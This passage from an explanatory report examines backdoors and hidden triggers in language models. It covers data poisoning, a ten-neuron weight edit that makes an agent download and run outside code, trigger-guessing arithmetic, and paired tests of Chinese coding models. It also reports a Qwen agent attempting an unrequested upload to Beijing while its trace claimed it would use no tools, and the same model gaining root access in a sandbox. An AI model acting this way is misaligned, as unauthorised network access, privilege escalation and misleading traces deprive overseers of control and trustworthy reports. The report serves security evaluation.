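A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to plant the backdoor reliably in models of any size. With 250, models of all four sizes ended training with a rise of more than 200. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of its training tokens. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution of the poisoned documents.

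In two further experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. The team partly retrained a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German on a trigger. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing Llama's clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made very little difference to the attack. The model still scored about as well on ordinary benchmarks as one fine-tuned on clean data alone.

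Anyone who can publish on the web could easily post 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27 per cent of one widely used training dataset. That is more than a thousand times the share that was enough to backdoor the largest model in their study.

But the experiment did not demonstrate a complete attack. Gibberish output is a nuisance, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that produce flawed code or get around safety rules. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic safety training, and it gradually weakened when they kept training the German-switching model on clean text. They also did not test models larger than 13 billion weights, and the leading Chinese open-weight models are many times that size. Anthropic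 also argues that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting any chosen text into the training data, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

The 250-document figure also matters less for a model's maker than for an outsider, because a maker could poison its own model with as many documents as it liked. The study mainly makes it more plausible that an outsider could poison a model without the maker's knowledge. Chinese intelligence could try this on an American model, and another outsider could try it on a Chinese one, so the study adds little to the case for judging models by their country of origin.

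### Microsoft's ten neurons

In November 2026 Microsoft researchers reported a backdoor that needed no poisoned documents or retraining. Changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons was enough, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). A neuron is a small unit in a model that combines incoming numbers using its weights and passes on the result. The altered model behaved normally in standard safety evaluations.

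TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test in which researchers changed ten neurons in a model with eight billion weights. They then asked the model, running as an agent, to repair a faulty server. The agent worked as expected for three turns. When the server returned an ordinary "connection refused" error, the agent issued a command to download and run an outside program. The researchers could equally have used a date as the trigger instead of the error.

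The attacker must be able to change the stored weights. A hacked employee account, development system or storage server could give that access, so models that a company trains itself are at risk as well as those from foreign suppliers. The attacker may not need much skill. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who led the work, said that Anthropic's Claude had discovered much of the technique by itself.

Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, said the "framing gets ahead of the evidence" but agreed that the research warrants preparation.

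The result also complicates an earlier judgement by Banerjee and Aarne, who gave direct changes to the weights a lower priority because such changes are easy to detect. Their examples were crude changes that leave obvious traces, namely setting weights to zero and adding random noise. Noise on that scale also makes the whole model perform worse. Microsoft's edit left the model's ordinary work intact, so a performance test would miss it. They were right that the change leaves traces, since comparing the weights with the originals reveals it. But if the maker planted the backdoor before release, the customer has no clean original to compare.

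### Laboratory models and released ones

In all three experiments, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. They did not check whether any released Chinese model had a backdoor hidden by its maker. The experiments are therefore not evidence that any such model contains one, but they do suggest that it is technically plausible.

Matsuoka warns against this confusion and also treats a model's national origin as neither evidence of a backdoor nor a technical category of risk. He is right that it isn't evidence, because the legal pressure a government can put on a company would be the same if the company's models had no backdoors.

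Banerjee and Aarne describe one backdoor in a released Chinese model. They write that in 2025 a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" placed malicious text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the text, and that users could then get past R1's safety rules. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so the claim needs independent confirmation. Even if it is correct, the backdoor was an outsider's attack on DeepSeek.

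### Why guessing the trigger fails

A tester who suspects a backdoor might try to set it off by trying every possible trigger. Suppose the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the trigger is three tokens long. Each position could hold any of the 100,000, so the number of candidates is

100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000 = 10^15.

At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take 10^12 seconds, or about 32,000 years. On average, the tester would find the right one after about 16,000 years.

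The time needed to test every possible trigger rises steeply with the trigger's length. The same tester could cover every one-token trigger in 100 seconds and every two-token trigger in about four months. A million testers in parallel could cover every three-token trigger in less than 12 days, but four-token triggers would take them about 3,200 years.

In the fine-tuning experiments, phrases that resembled the trigger generally didn't set off the backdoor, so a tester who had two of the three tokens right might still see only a normal answer. The tester must also recognise the bad behaviour. Gibberish is obvious, but a subtle flaw in a page of working code could be mistaken for an accidental one, as could a flaw in the software that the Banbury engineers inspected.

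The calculation assumes that the trigger could be anything, but in practice an attacker's choice is more limited. Somebody has to get an arbitrary phrase in front of the model at the right moment. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence using its agents inside Western companies to place a passphrase in the files that a coding model will read. An organization's name or a date needs no such help, but it is much easier to guess. A tester can set the computer's clock forward, or ask for the same program on behalf of a hundred different ministries. The attacker could respond by making the backdoor require both a particular date and a particular ministry's name.

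Testing likely triggers is still worthwhile because it takes little effort, but a clean result covers only the triggers tested. Some researchers try to avoid guessing by searching the model's weights for signs of a trigger.

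## Testing whether a model treats users differently

Testers cannot try every possible trigger, but they can try likely ones, such as a country, a ministry or a political cause. They usually run a paired behavioural test, which gives a model the same task many times, changes only the stated user or topic, and compares the results. Three companies have published such tests on Chinese coding models since November 2025, and each found that at least one model wrote less secure code for some users than for others.

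### How a paired test works

Suppose a tester suspects that a model weakens router firmware for one electricity company. She asks it several hundred times to write a router's login page. The system prompt (standing text that comes before the user's request) describes the customer as the electricity company in half the runs and as a football club in the other half.

She needs many runs because a model picks each piece of text partly at random. The same prompt can produce a secure login page one time and a flawed one the next, so a single bad answer proves little. A few dozen runs would be enough if the hidden "service0417" account appeared in every program for the electricity company and in none for the club, but the published differences are much smaller and take more runs to detect.

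The two prompts should also differ in only one respect. If one prompt mentions the electricity company and the other mentions no customer, the tester can't tell whether the model reacted to that company or would react to any large organisation.

### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose 30 per cent of the programs a model writes for one group of users have a serious flaw, and the tester wants to detect a rise to 35.7 per cent for another group, a relative rise of 19 per cent.

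She first chooses how often she is willing to be wrong. At a significance level of 5 per cent, the test will report a difference one time in 20 when there is none. With a power of 80 per cent, it will detect a real difference of this size four times in five. The number of trials per group is then roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two flaw rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the bell curve that match the chosen significance and power. The part in square brackets measures how much the results scatter by chance. It comes to 0.21 + 0.2296 = 0.4396, and the squared difference is 0.057² = 0.00325, so

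n = 7.84 × 0.4396 / 0.00325 ≈ 1,060.

The tester needs about 1,060 trials per group. If she ran only 100 per group and both true rates were 30 per cent, she would still see a gap of about 13 percentage points or more one time in 20, by chance. Thirteen points is more than twice the gap she is looking for.

The formula works only if the trials are independent, but answers to the same task tend to resemble each other. A tester who has the model write a thousand login pages learns little about how it writes encryption code. Trying many triggers also produces false positives. If a tester tries 100 harmless phrases at the 5 per cent significance level, about five will appear to make a difference by chance.

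### CrowdStrike on DeepSeek-R1

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights itself, so any filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the answers.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and they added phrases such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They tested 121 settings and ran every task five times in each, collecting 250 answers per setting and 30,250 in total.

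When the prompt included no added context, R1 produced vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time. Adding that the code was for "an industrial control system based in Tibet" raised the rate to 27.2 per cent, a relative increase of 43 per cent, which CrowdStrike described as "almost 50%". Mentions of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

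Taken alone, the Tibet result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 250 answers on each side, chance would produce a gap that large about three times in 100. But CrowdStrike had some 120 settings to compare with the baseline, so about six would probably have reached that level by chance. CrowdStrike does not say whether it corrected for this, and it gives no rates for the other settings.

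Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out its most egregious results, and assumed that the rates for Taiwan and Hong Kong were lower. The topics CrowdStrike names are all sensitive in Beijing, but this supports its findings only weakly, because six of the eight places, groups and disputes on its list were sensitive there and chance findings would mostly have fallen on such topics too.

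CrowdStrike found a sharper difference in a follow-up experiment. It asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur group, in a prompt that combined several triggers. R1 built a working site with sign-up forms and an administrator's panel, but anyone could open the panel without logging in. The researchers repeated the request and found severe flaws every time. In 35 per cent of the versions, R1 protected the stored passwords poorly or not at all. The flaws were much milder when they asked for a football fan club's website.

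R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes R1's reasoning trace, the working text some models produce before an answer, described the group as sensitive and included a full plan for the program, but R1 then refused to write it. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch", but the name is misleading because nobody can use it to shut anything down.

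### Booz Allen's four Chinese models

*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the large American government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, attracted more political attention. The company ran the tests in May and, according to Fox News, published the report late that month. It issued a press release on 5 June.

Booz Allen compared four Chinese models (Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) with one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on eight tasks. Four tasks required writing new programs, three required changing existing ones, and one required finding ten flaws that the testers had planted. The company used CrowdStrike's opening sentence and several similar phrases, and added neutral customers such as a local restaurant.

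The report mentions "more than 2,800 trials". The technical appendix lists 3,389 runs, but Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities. It attributes the difference to refusals, but they can hardly explain all of it, because 70 per cent of the runs were not scored and only one model refused that often even on politically sensitive tasks. Spread evenly over five models and 27 settings, the scored runs would come to seven or eight per combination. Some combinations presumably had more, because Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times.

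The most quoted result, from Booz Allen, is that Qwen3-Coder produced "130% more security vulnerabilities" when told it was coding for the US government. This is the increase in an average vulnerability score when the prompt ended "for a United States federal agency" instead of naming no customer. A rise from 1.0 to 2.3, for example, would give the same percentage. The figure does not mean that 130% more programs were vulnerable, and Booz Allen does not report a margin of error or the number of runs.

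The choice of baseline is another weakness. A model might write a longer, more complicated program for any government agency, leaving more room for mistakes. Booz Allen also tested "a People's Republic of China central government agency", which would be a suitable comparison, but it did not publish that result beside the American one.

Two other Chinese models had increases of 20 and 5 per cent, and Kimi's score did not change. The press release describes all three increases as significant, but that is hard to accept for the 5 per cent rise without a margin of error. Claude's score fell by 18 per cent, so the American model also treated users differently, but in the government's favour. Kimi had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. The test included only one American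 model, so readers cannot infer much about country of origin from the scores.

The evidence on refusals is clearer. Booz Allen wrote 20 requests for tools that American agencies might want, such as software to detect Volt Typhoon's methods. The average refusal rates were:

| Model | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 54% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% |

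To check whether the models objected to helping American agencies in general, Booz Allen wrote matching requests about Russia. It claims that every Chinese model refused the request about China and accepted the one about Russia "in all cases", which contradicts its own refusal rates. Its list of prompts also shows that only nine of the eleven requests about China have a Russian counterpart. The two without one ask for an app for Chinese whistleblowers and an app for the Uyghur diaspora. The models may well treat the two countries differently, but the data don't support the claim that they always do.

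Booz Allen acknowledges that it saw no backdoors in the code and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. It still proposes banning such models from government and critical infrastructure.

### Hirundo on Qwen3-Coder

The third study, Luria's (2026) *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, appeared on 21 October 2026. His company, Hirundo, asked a version of Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion weights to build apps for different customers. Apps for "a US defense contractor" were 19 per cent more likely to be hackable than apps for "a Chinese defense contractor".

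*ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), a Russian news article, reports underlying rates of 70 per cent for the American contractor and 59 per cent for the Chinese one. The difference is 11 percentage points, which gives the 19 per cent relative rise. Detecting this difference takes just under 300 apps per customer, far fewer than in the earlier example, which had the same relative rise.

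The comparison is better controlled than Booz Allen's because both prompts name a defence contractor and only the country changes. The scoring is also more concrete, since each rate is the share of apps on which an attack succeeded (三村, 2026, *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*).

Hirundo also reported that apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 per cent more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets. It reported that apps for the American contractor were still 27 per cent more likely to be hackable than apps for a neutral customer when the prompt included an instruction to write secure code.

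The company then altered the model to remove what it calls its "CCP alignment", its training in the Chinese Communist Party's views. Luria writes that all three gaps disappeared and that the altered model built working apps on ten other tasks as often as the original. This is the most interesting result of the three studies because it tests a cause and doesn't only measure a difference. But further training of any kind might blur such a small effect, so a good control would be a second copy given the same amount of training on politically neutral material. Showing that a gap has gone also takes many trials, since detecting a remaining difference between 60 and 65 per cent would take nearly 1,500 apps per customer.

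The Chinese contractor did badly too, since attackers could break into more than half of its apps. AI models from every country commonly produce insecure code. The security company Veracode found vulnerabilities in 38 per cent of the code it tested from 18 models, according to TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*. The tests and scoring differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. But a developer who checks code only when the customer is American would miss most of the flaws.

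### What the US government tested

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, has evaluated Chinese models since September 2025. VentureBeat cites a NIST finding that DeepSeek was 12 times more susceptible to agent hijacking.

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them instead of its user's request. Anyone who can send the agent an email can try this, so an agent that falls for it has a vulnerability, which is not evidence of a backdoor. Hijacking tests compare one model with another, while paired tests compare how one model behaves towards different users. A model could resist every hijacking attempt and still contain a backdoor, because the testers supply the malicious instructions and do not search for a hidden trigger.

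### Why the code might get worse

The three headline results measure different things:

| Study and model | Prompts compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, DeepSeek-R1 | No customer; an industrial control system in Tibet | Share of answers with vulnerable code | 19% and 27.2% |
| Booz Allen, Qwen3-Coder | No customer; a US federal agency | Average vulnerability score | 130% higher for the agency |
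| Hirundo, Qwen3-Coder | A Chinese defence contractor; an American one | Share of apps that an attack could breach | 59% and 70% |

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 specifically to write insecure code, though deliberate sabotage is the explanation that worries governments most. The size of the effect supports CrowdStrike's view. Someone who plants a backdoor wants it to work reliably, but R1 wrote acceptable code for the Tibetan control system nearly three-quarters of the time. The flaws were also ordinary ones that any attacker could use, such as missing login checks and passwords written into the code.

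A state that attacks thousands of targets could still benefit from a modest rise in flaws, which would be easier to deny than a large one. Better evidence of intent would be one unusual flaw, such as the "service0417" account, that kept appearing for one customer and almost never for others. Behaviour alone often doesn't show the motive, as when a Qwen model tried to upload a file to Beijing during a security test, which The Indian Express describes in *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*.

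CrowdStrike preferred to explain its result as a side effect of political censorship. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training a model to follow these rules may teach it to associate words such as "Falun Gong" with something bad, which could then affect its work on unrelated tasks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow subject makes a model behave badly on others.

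The refusals and reasoning traces fit this explanation. In response to one request for air-defence code, MiniMax M2.5 cited a rule against military assistance, then wrote the code anyway. Booz Allen found that the program was buggier than usual and tried to load six software packages that do not exist. The quoted trace shows a conflict over whether to help, but no plan to weaken the program. The result from Hirundo also fits, since the gaps closed when Hirundo removed the political training.

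Censorship is a weaker explanation for the results for American customers, because Chinese companies have no obvious reason to train a model to treat a US federal agency as a forbidden topic. Both CrowdStrike and Booz Allen included the Islamic State among their phrases, but neither published the flaw rate for it. If code for the Islamic State was also worse, the models may react to any group that their training data describes in hostile terms. Researchers could then look for the same effect in Western models.

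Sensitivity to wording could explain part of the difference. Secure Code Warrior, which sells training in secure programming, tested more than 30 models and found that carefully chosen security rules cut the measured risk by up to 70 per cent, while vague instructions did little. If prompts matter that much, one phrase about a customer could shift the flaw rate for reasons unrelated to politics. The right check is how much the rate varies among neutral customers. If, for example, R1's flaw rate varied between 14 and 26 per cent across restaurants, car makers and shops, a rate of 27 per cent for Tibet would be unremarkable. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen both tested neutral customers but did not publish this variation.

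Grading errors can also distort the results. CrowdStrike had an AI model grade every answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and a human checked 85 of them. The AI grader identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy. If it made the same errors for every customer, they would tend to hide a real difference. But if it gave a program a worse score because the word "Uyghur" appeared in it, the errors could create a false difference. The human check covered fewer than one answer per setting on average, so it could not reveal such a bias.

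Refusals also distort the scores by changing which tasks are counted. If a model refuses one customer's easy tasks but attempts the hard ones, its answers to that customer will contain more flaws on average, even if it writes each program as carefully as it does for the other customer. Testers can avoid this by comparing only tasks that the model completed for both customers.

If the effect CrowdStrike found is real, it seems most likely to be a side effect of political training. Booz Allen's 130 per cent figure is harder to interpret because the published comparison does not separate the American government from other official customers.

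### Commercial interests and attempts to repeat the results

All three companies have a commercial interest in the subject. CrowdStrike sells security software, and Booz Allen sells AI evaluation to the government it is advising. Hirundo sells a method for removing unwanted behaviour from models, and its study presents that method alongside the problem. These interests don't make the results wrong, but they are a reason to want the full data.

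The studies support each other only loosely. Booz Allen borrowed much of CrowdStrike's design, but its main result concerns the US government rather than Tibet or Falun Gong. Hirundo and Booz Allen agree most closely. Both found that Qwen3-Coder wrote worse code for an American government or defence customer, but they used different baselines and measures, so neither repeated the other's test.

Little criticism has been published. OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, mentions that some experts question Booz Allen's methods but does not name the experts. Uren remains the most specific critic of CrowdStrike. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, told Politico that CrowdStrike's research showed the Chinese Communist Party would "use any tool at its disposal" against American security. Uren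 thought this claim was not entirely justified on technical grounds, though he still thought a company would be brave to use DeepSeek.

An independent laboratory could settle much of this at modest cost, because the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Coder are public. It would need to choose its comparisons in advance, run at least a thousand trials per customer across many tasks, and publish the rates for both neutral and political customers.

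## The Qwen upload attempt and the problem of proving intent

On 26 October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that an Alibaba model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a security test, although nobody had asked it to. The behaviour appeared about once in 100,000 actions. A thousand trials per customer would almost certainly miss something that rare, though they would be enough to study a flaw that appears in a third of a model's programs.

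The model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, came out in August as an open-weight preview of Alibaba's next generation, Qwen4. According to Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, it has 125 billion weights but uses only 6 billion at a time. Cohere ran it on its own computers, as many customers do. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* presents the incident as a warning to companies and government contractors that believe their data can't leave their systems if they host a model themselves. The weights alone can't open a network connection, but in an AI agent, other software carries out the commands the model writes, and one of those commands can be an upload.

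### The unprompted attempt

Cohere was using CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark for agents that do a security analyst's job. The task was to write a rule for detecting an attacker who uses curl, a common file-transfer program, to download malicious scripts into a computer's temporary folder and run them. Antipov (2026) points out in the Russian news report *Просили написать правило для антивируса — получили curl-запрос в Пекин* that a model can write such a rule without inspecting the machine or going online.

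The model inspected the machine anyway. It listed the files in the temporary folder, checked for the file-transfer programs curl and wget and some other tools, and read the DNS settings, which control how the machine looks up internet addresses. It then wrote a curl command to upload the text "PROBE_PAYLOAD_ABC123" to a bucket, a rented storage folder, at Alibaba Cloud in Beijing, and checked whether the upload had worked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*.

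The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no route to the internet. Cohere wrote that on a developer's laptop, the request "would have reached the foreign server before anyone noticed".

The text was a placeholder and contained no secrets. If the upload had succeeded, whoever ran the bucket would have learned little more than that a machine at a certain internet address could reach it. A programmer might send such text to check that a connection works, but a thief might also send it to check that data can get out before stealing any.

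Just before the upload, the model wrote in its reasoning trace that it would not use any tools, a detail Cohere put near the top of its post. This sounds like deception, but Antipov reports that the trace also referred to an earlier exchange of messages that never took place. A model that had lost track of the conversation could easily write a false statement about its next step without concealing anything. An operator has the same problem in either case, because the trace was a poor guide to what the agent would do.

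Cohere then ran the same prompt again from the start, and the model wrote a normal detection rule.

### When Cohere wrote the start of the command

To find out what had set off the upload, Cohere used a technique called prefilling, giving the model the beginning of its own command and collecting hundreds of completions. Prefilling measures how a model finishes a command that someone else has started, but not how often it would start one unprompted. For example, almost any model will complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", regardless of how often it mentions Paris unasked.

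In 23 to 36 per cent of these completions, the model filled in the address 169.254.169.254. Servers on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds use this address to get temporary keys for other cloud services. Cohere interpreted the requests as an attempt to steal credentials. That is possible, but legitimate programs routinely query the address, and a thief would need a second command to send the keys anywhere. Cohere's sandbox had no live keys to return, and Cohere conceded that the behavior does not prove intent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), a news report on the incident.

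Cohere next added curl's option for saving a download to disk. The share of completions that included a web address rose from 4 to 92 per cent, and the share that included a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5 to 23 per cent. An Alibaba file proxy was the most common of these hosts.

After the change, the share of completions naming a host on the watchlist rose from 0.5 to 23 per cent, mostly because the share containing any web address rose from 4 to 92 per cent. Among completions with an address, the share naming a watchlisted host only doubled, from about one in eight to one in four. Even the doubling is uncertain, because 0.5 per cent of a few hundred completions is one or two. The option also belongs to a command that fetches a file, whereas the original incident was an attempt to send one.

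Critics objected that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurred. They are right that none of the percentages in these tests estimates how often an ordinary user would see an upload attempt. But the objection doesn't apply to the original attempt, which Cohere says happened without any prefilling.

### One call in 100,000

Cohere put the rate of the unprompted behaviour at fewer than one call in 100,000 across its evaluations. Suppose the rate is exactly one in 100,000 and each call is independent. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in *n* calls is

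1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n.

For 100,000 calls this comes to only 63 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, a tester needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99999) ≈ 300,000 calls.

A tester who made 1,000 calls would have a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. A busy service has the opposite problem. At 10 million agent actions a week, the same rate gives

10,000,000 × 0.00001 = 100 cases a week,

which is the figure Cohere used. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* gives it as an upper limit, because the reported rate was "fewer than" one in 100,000.

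The estimate is very rough. If it came from a single case in exactly 100,000 calls, the true rate could plausibly be between one in 4 million and one in 18,000. The busy service would then have from two or three cases a week to more than 550. The rate also depends on the agent's task. Agents that write security rules about curl may be unusually likely to start using it, while agents that summarise emails may never do so.

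An average rate can't distinguish a random quirk from a backdoor either. A model that misbehaves at random in one call out of 100,000 has the same average as one that always misbehaves in response to a trigger found in one prompt out of 100,000. Cohere's re-run is more useful, because a reliable trigger in the prompt should have caused another upload attempt, and none occurred. The trigger could still have been something that differed between the two runs, such as the conversation the model invented.

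### A training habit or a planted call home

Companies train agents in thousands of practice environments, rewarding them when they finish a task. The Indian Express explains that if many of Alibaba's environments stored files on Alibaba's own cloud, the model could have learned to save files there by default. This kind of training also produces reward hacks, which IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* describes as shortcuts that earn credit without completing the task as intended. Under this explanation, the model attempted the upload because it was repeating a behavior from training in a setting where it didn't belong.

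The other explanation is that someone at Alibaba, or someone else with access to the model's training, taught it to contact a server in China. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* demonstrates the general method on another Qwen model, which was fine-tuned to collect passwords and send them to a fixed address when given an ordinary-looking phrase.

The two explanations lead one to expect different things:

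| | Training habit | Planted call home |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Varies, and may not exist | An address the attacker controls |
| Data sent | Whatever is at hand, even dummy text | Something worth having, such as passwords |
| Timing | Erratic, and sensitive to small changes in wording | Reliable once the trigger appears |
| Other behaviour | Oddities that have nothing to do with China | Mostly normal |

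The security company Check Point tested the first of these predictions by replaying the incident 64 times. It described the test in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), published three days after Cohere's post. According to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026), Check Point supplied the recorded command up to and including the test string, and the model filled in the destination. The model produced 52 different hosts, including some that looked like local network addresses and some that were invalid.

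If each completion named one host, no host can have appeared in more than 13 of the replays, or about a fifth. That makes a planted address unlikely, and a spy would gain nothing by sending a stolen file to a server that doesn't exist.

Check Point also swapped the order of "curl" and "wget" in a command earlier in the session that checks for available tools, and this changed how often the model went on to write a curl network command. This fits a habit better than a backdoor, since an attacker would be unlikely to want a backdoor to depend on the order of two program names.

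Both experiments begin after the model has started to use a tool, as Check Point acknowledges, so they can't show how often a fresh task would lead to an upload, or why this one did. Starting there is understandable, because at a rate of one in 100,000 calls, collecting 64 unprompted uploads would take about 6.4 million calls. Wes argues that the replays weaken the case for a fixed destination but don't mean the user had authorised the upload.

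The model's other odd behavior also looks like a habit learned in training that rewarded it for getting past obstacles. In a separate offline test, it tried to set up a disk in the computer's memory without administrator rights. When the system refused, it used a Linux trick to give itself root status, the highest level of control. This is worrying in an agent, but it has no connection with China.

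Cohere reported similar behaviour in builds of the model from four publishers. These builds may not be independent evidence, because publishers often repackage the same weights. Willison, for example, ran compressed versions prepared by another company, Unsloth. The finding makes it unlikely that one publisher tampered with its copy, and points instead to the weights that all the builds share. Both explanations already place the cause in those weights, so the finding does not favour either one.

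A careful attacker could disguise a backdoor as a habit learned in training, perhaps by making the model contact the attacker's server rarely and send dummy text first. With enough users, even rare contacts would reveal some networks where the model runs with open internet access. But the model would also need to use a working address, and Check Point found little sign of that in its replays. A training habit seems clearly more likely, although the evidence for it is still indirect.

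### The reviewer, the rival and Alibaba

After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere published the raw traces and a script for repeating its tests on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. An early sceptic who reviewed the traces found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its intent, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny. This supports the first part of Cohere's account but settles less about Alibaba, because the traces record what the model did and not how it was trained.

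Cohere has a commercial interest, since it sells its own models to businesses and governments as "sovereign AI" and competes with free models such as Qwen. The test came from Cohere Cyber, a new business that Cohere has tied to its planned purchase of AISLE, and Cohere used the post to promote its own models as an alternative. The post appeared days after the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, and in it Cohere asked governments to say whether such restrictions cover models running on their own computers.

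Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, also went somewhat beyond the evidence when he said that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". Cohere had documented one unprompted attempt by one model, whereas Bot Mutiny cites a count of more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen.

Cohere was fairly careful about the question of intent, though. It disclosed that the behaviour was rare and that a clean re-run had gone normally, and said it could not tell whether the attempt was deliberate. Another co-founder, Ivan Zhang, told TechCrunch that it was "really hard to assign intention or motivation", and that Cohere had seen its own models try creative ways to break out of their sandboxes. A company trying only to damage a competitor would probably not have mentioned its own models' behaviour.

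CNA reported that Alibaba was not immediately available for comment when the story broke, which was outside its business hours. The company seems not to have replied publicly by mid-November. Its silence is weak evidence either way, since it may have legal or commercial reasons not to discuss its training data. A denial would not have proved much either, because China's intelligence law imposes secrecy.

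### What would settle intent

Cohere believes nobody outside the lab that trained the model can say whether the behaviour is an accident. Training records would be the most direct evidence. Alibaba could search its practice environments for the bucket's address and the test string. Finding the same upload in hundreds of routine exercises would come close to proving that the behaviour was an accident. Finding no match would show much less, because models often combine fragments that never appeared together in training. Alibaba would also have to let outsiders check the records, since it could otherwise leave out anything embarrassing.

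Alibaba presumably also keeps earlier versions of the model. If the behavior first appeared after a round of general training on agent tasks, that would support the innocent explanation. If it appeared after someone added a small, unexplained set of examples, investigators could read those examples and ask that person about them.

The bucket is another lead, though its Alibaba Cloud address doesn't show that Alibaba controlled it, because anyone can rent storage there. Alibaba Cloud's records could show whether the bucket ever existed, who opened it, and whether other machines had sent files to it. If it never existed, that would be strong evidence that the model made the address up. Finding real documents from many companies in it would be strong evidence of spying, regardless of who rented it.

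Outsiders can't see these records, but they have the weights and can look for a reliable trigger. If some name, date or phrase raised the rate of uploads from one in 100,000 to nine in ten, the behaviour could no longer be a random quirk. Testers would still have to check what the model sent and where. If any question about curl made the model send dummy text to a different address each time, the behaviour would still look like a habit learned in training. If the name of one electricity company made it send real passwords to a single working server, an innocent explanation would be very hard to find, as it was for the master password in Juniper's firewalls.

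A failed search would not clear the model. Wes recommends withholding broad autonomy from it while the investigation continues, arguing that the attempt was unsafe whatever caused it. Cohere's advice to block outgoing connections that an agent doesn't need rests on the same reasoning, and neither precaution requires knowing what Alibaba intended.

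## Searching a model's weights for a hidden trigger

Guessing a trigger by typing prompts works only if the trigger is very short or obvious, but someone with the weights can skip most of the guessing. They can see the probability the model gives to every possible next token, not only the token it picks. They can also record the numbers that pass between layers while the model processes a prompt. If they have an earlier version of the model, they can subtract one set of weights from the other to see what later training changed. A weight scan uses this information to shorten the list of possible triggers or to find topics that make the model behave unusually.

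A customer of a hosted model cannot do any of this, because the provider keeps the weights. In this respect, an open-weight model from DeepSeek or Alibaba is easier to check than a closed model from an American company.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a scanner that needs only the model's files (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., *The Trigger in the Haystack*). It is designed for an examiner who knows neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour and has no clean version of the model for comparison.

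Suppose the router maker scans the model that adds the hidden "service0417" account to one electricity company's firmware. An attacker planted this backdoor by fine-tuning the model on thousands of coding requests, many naming the company.

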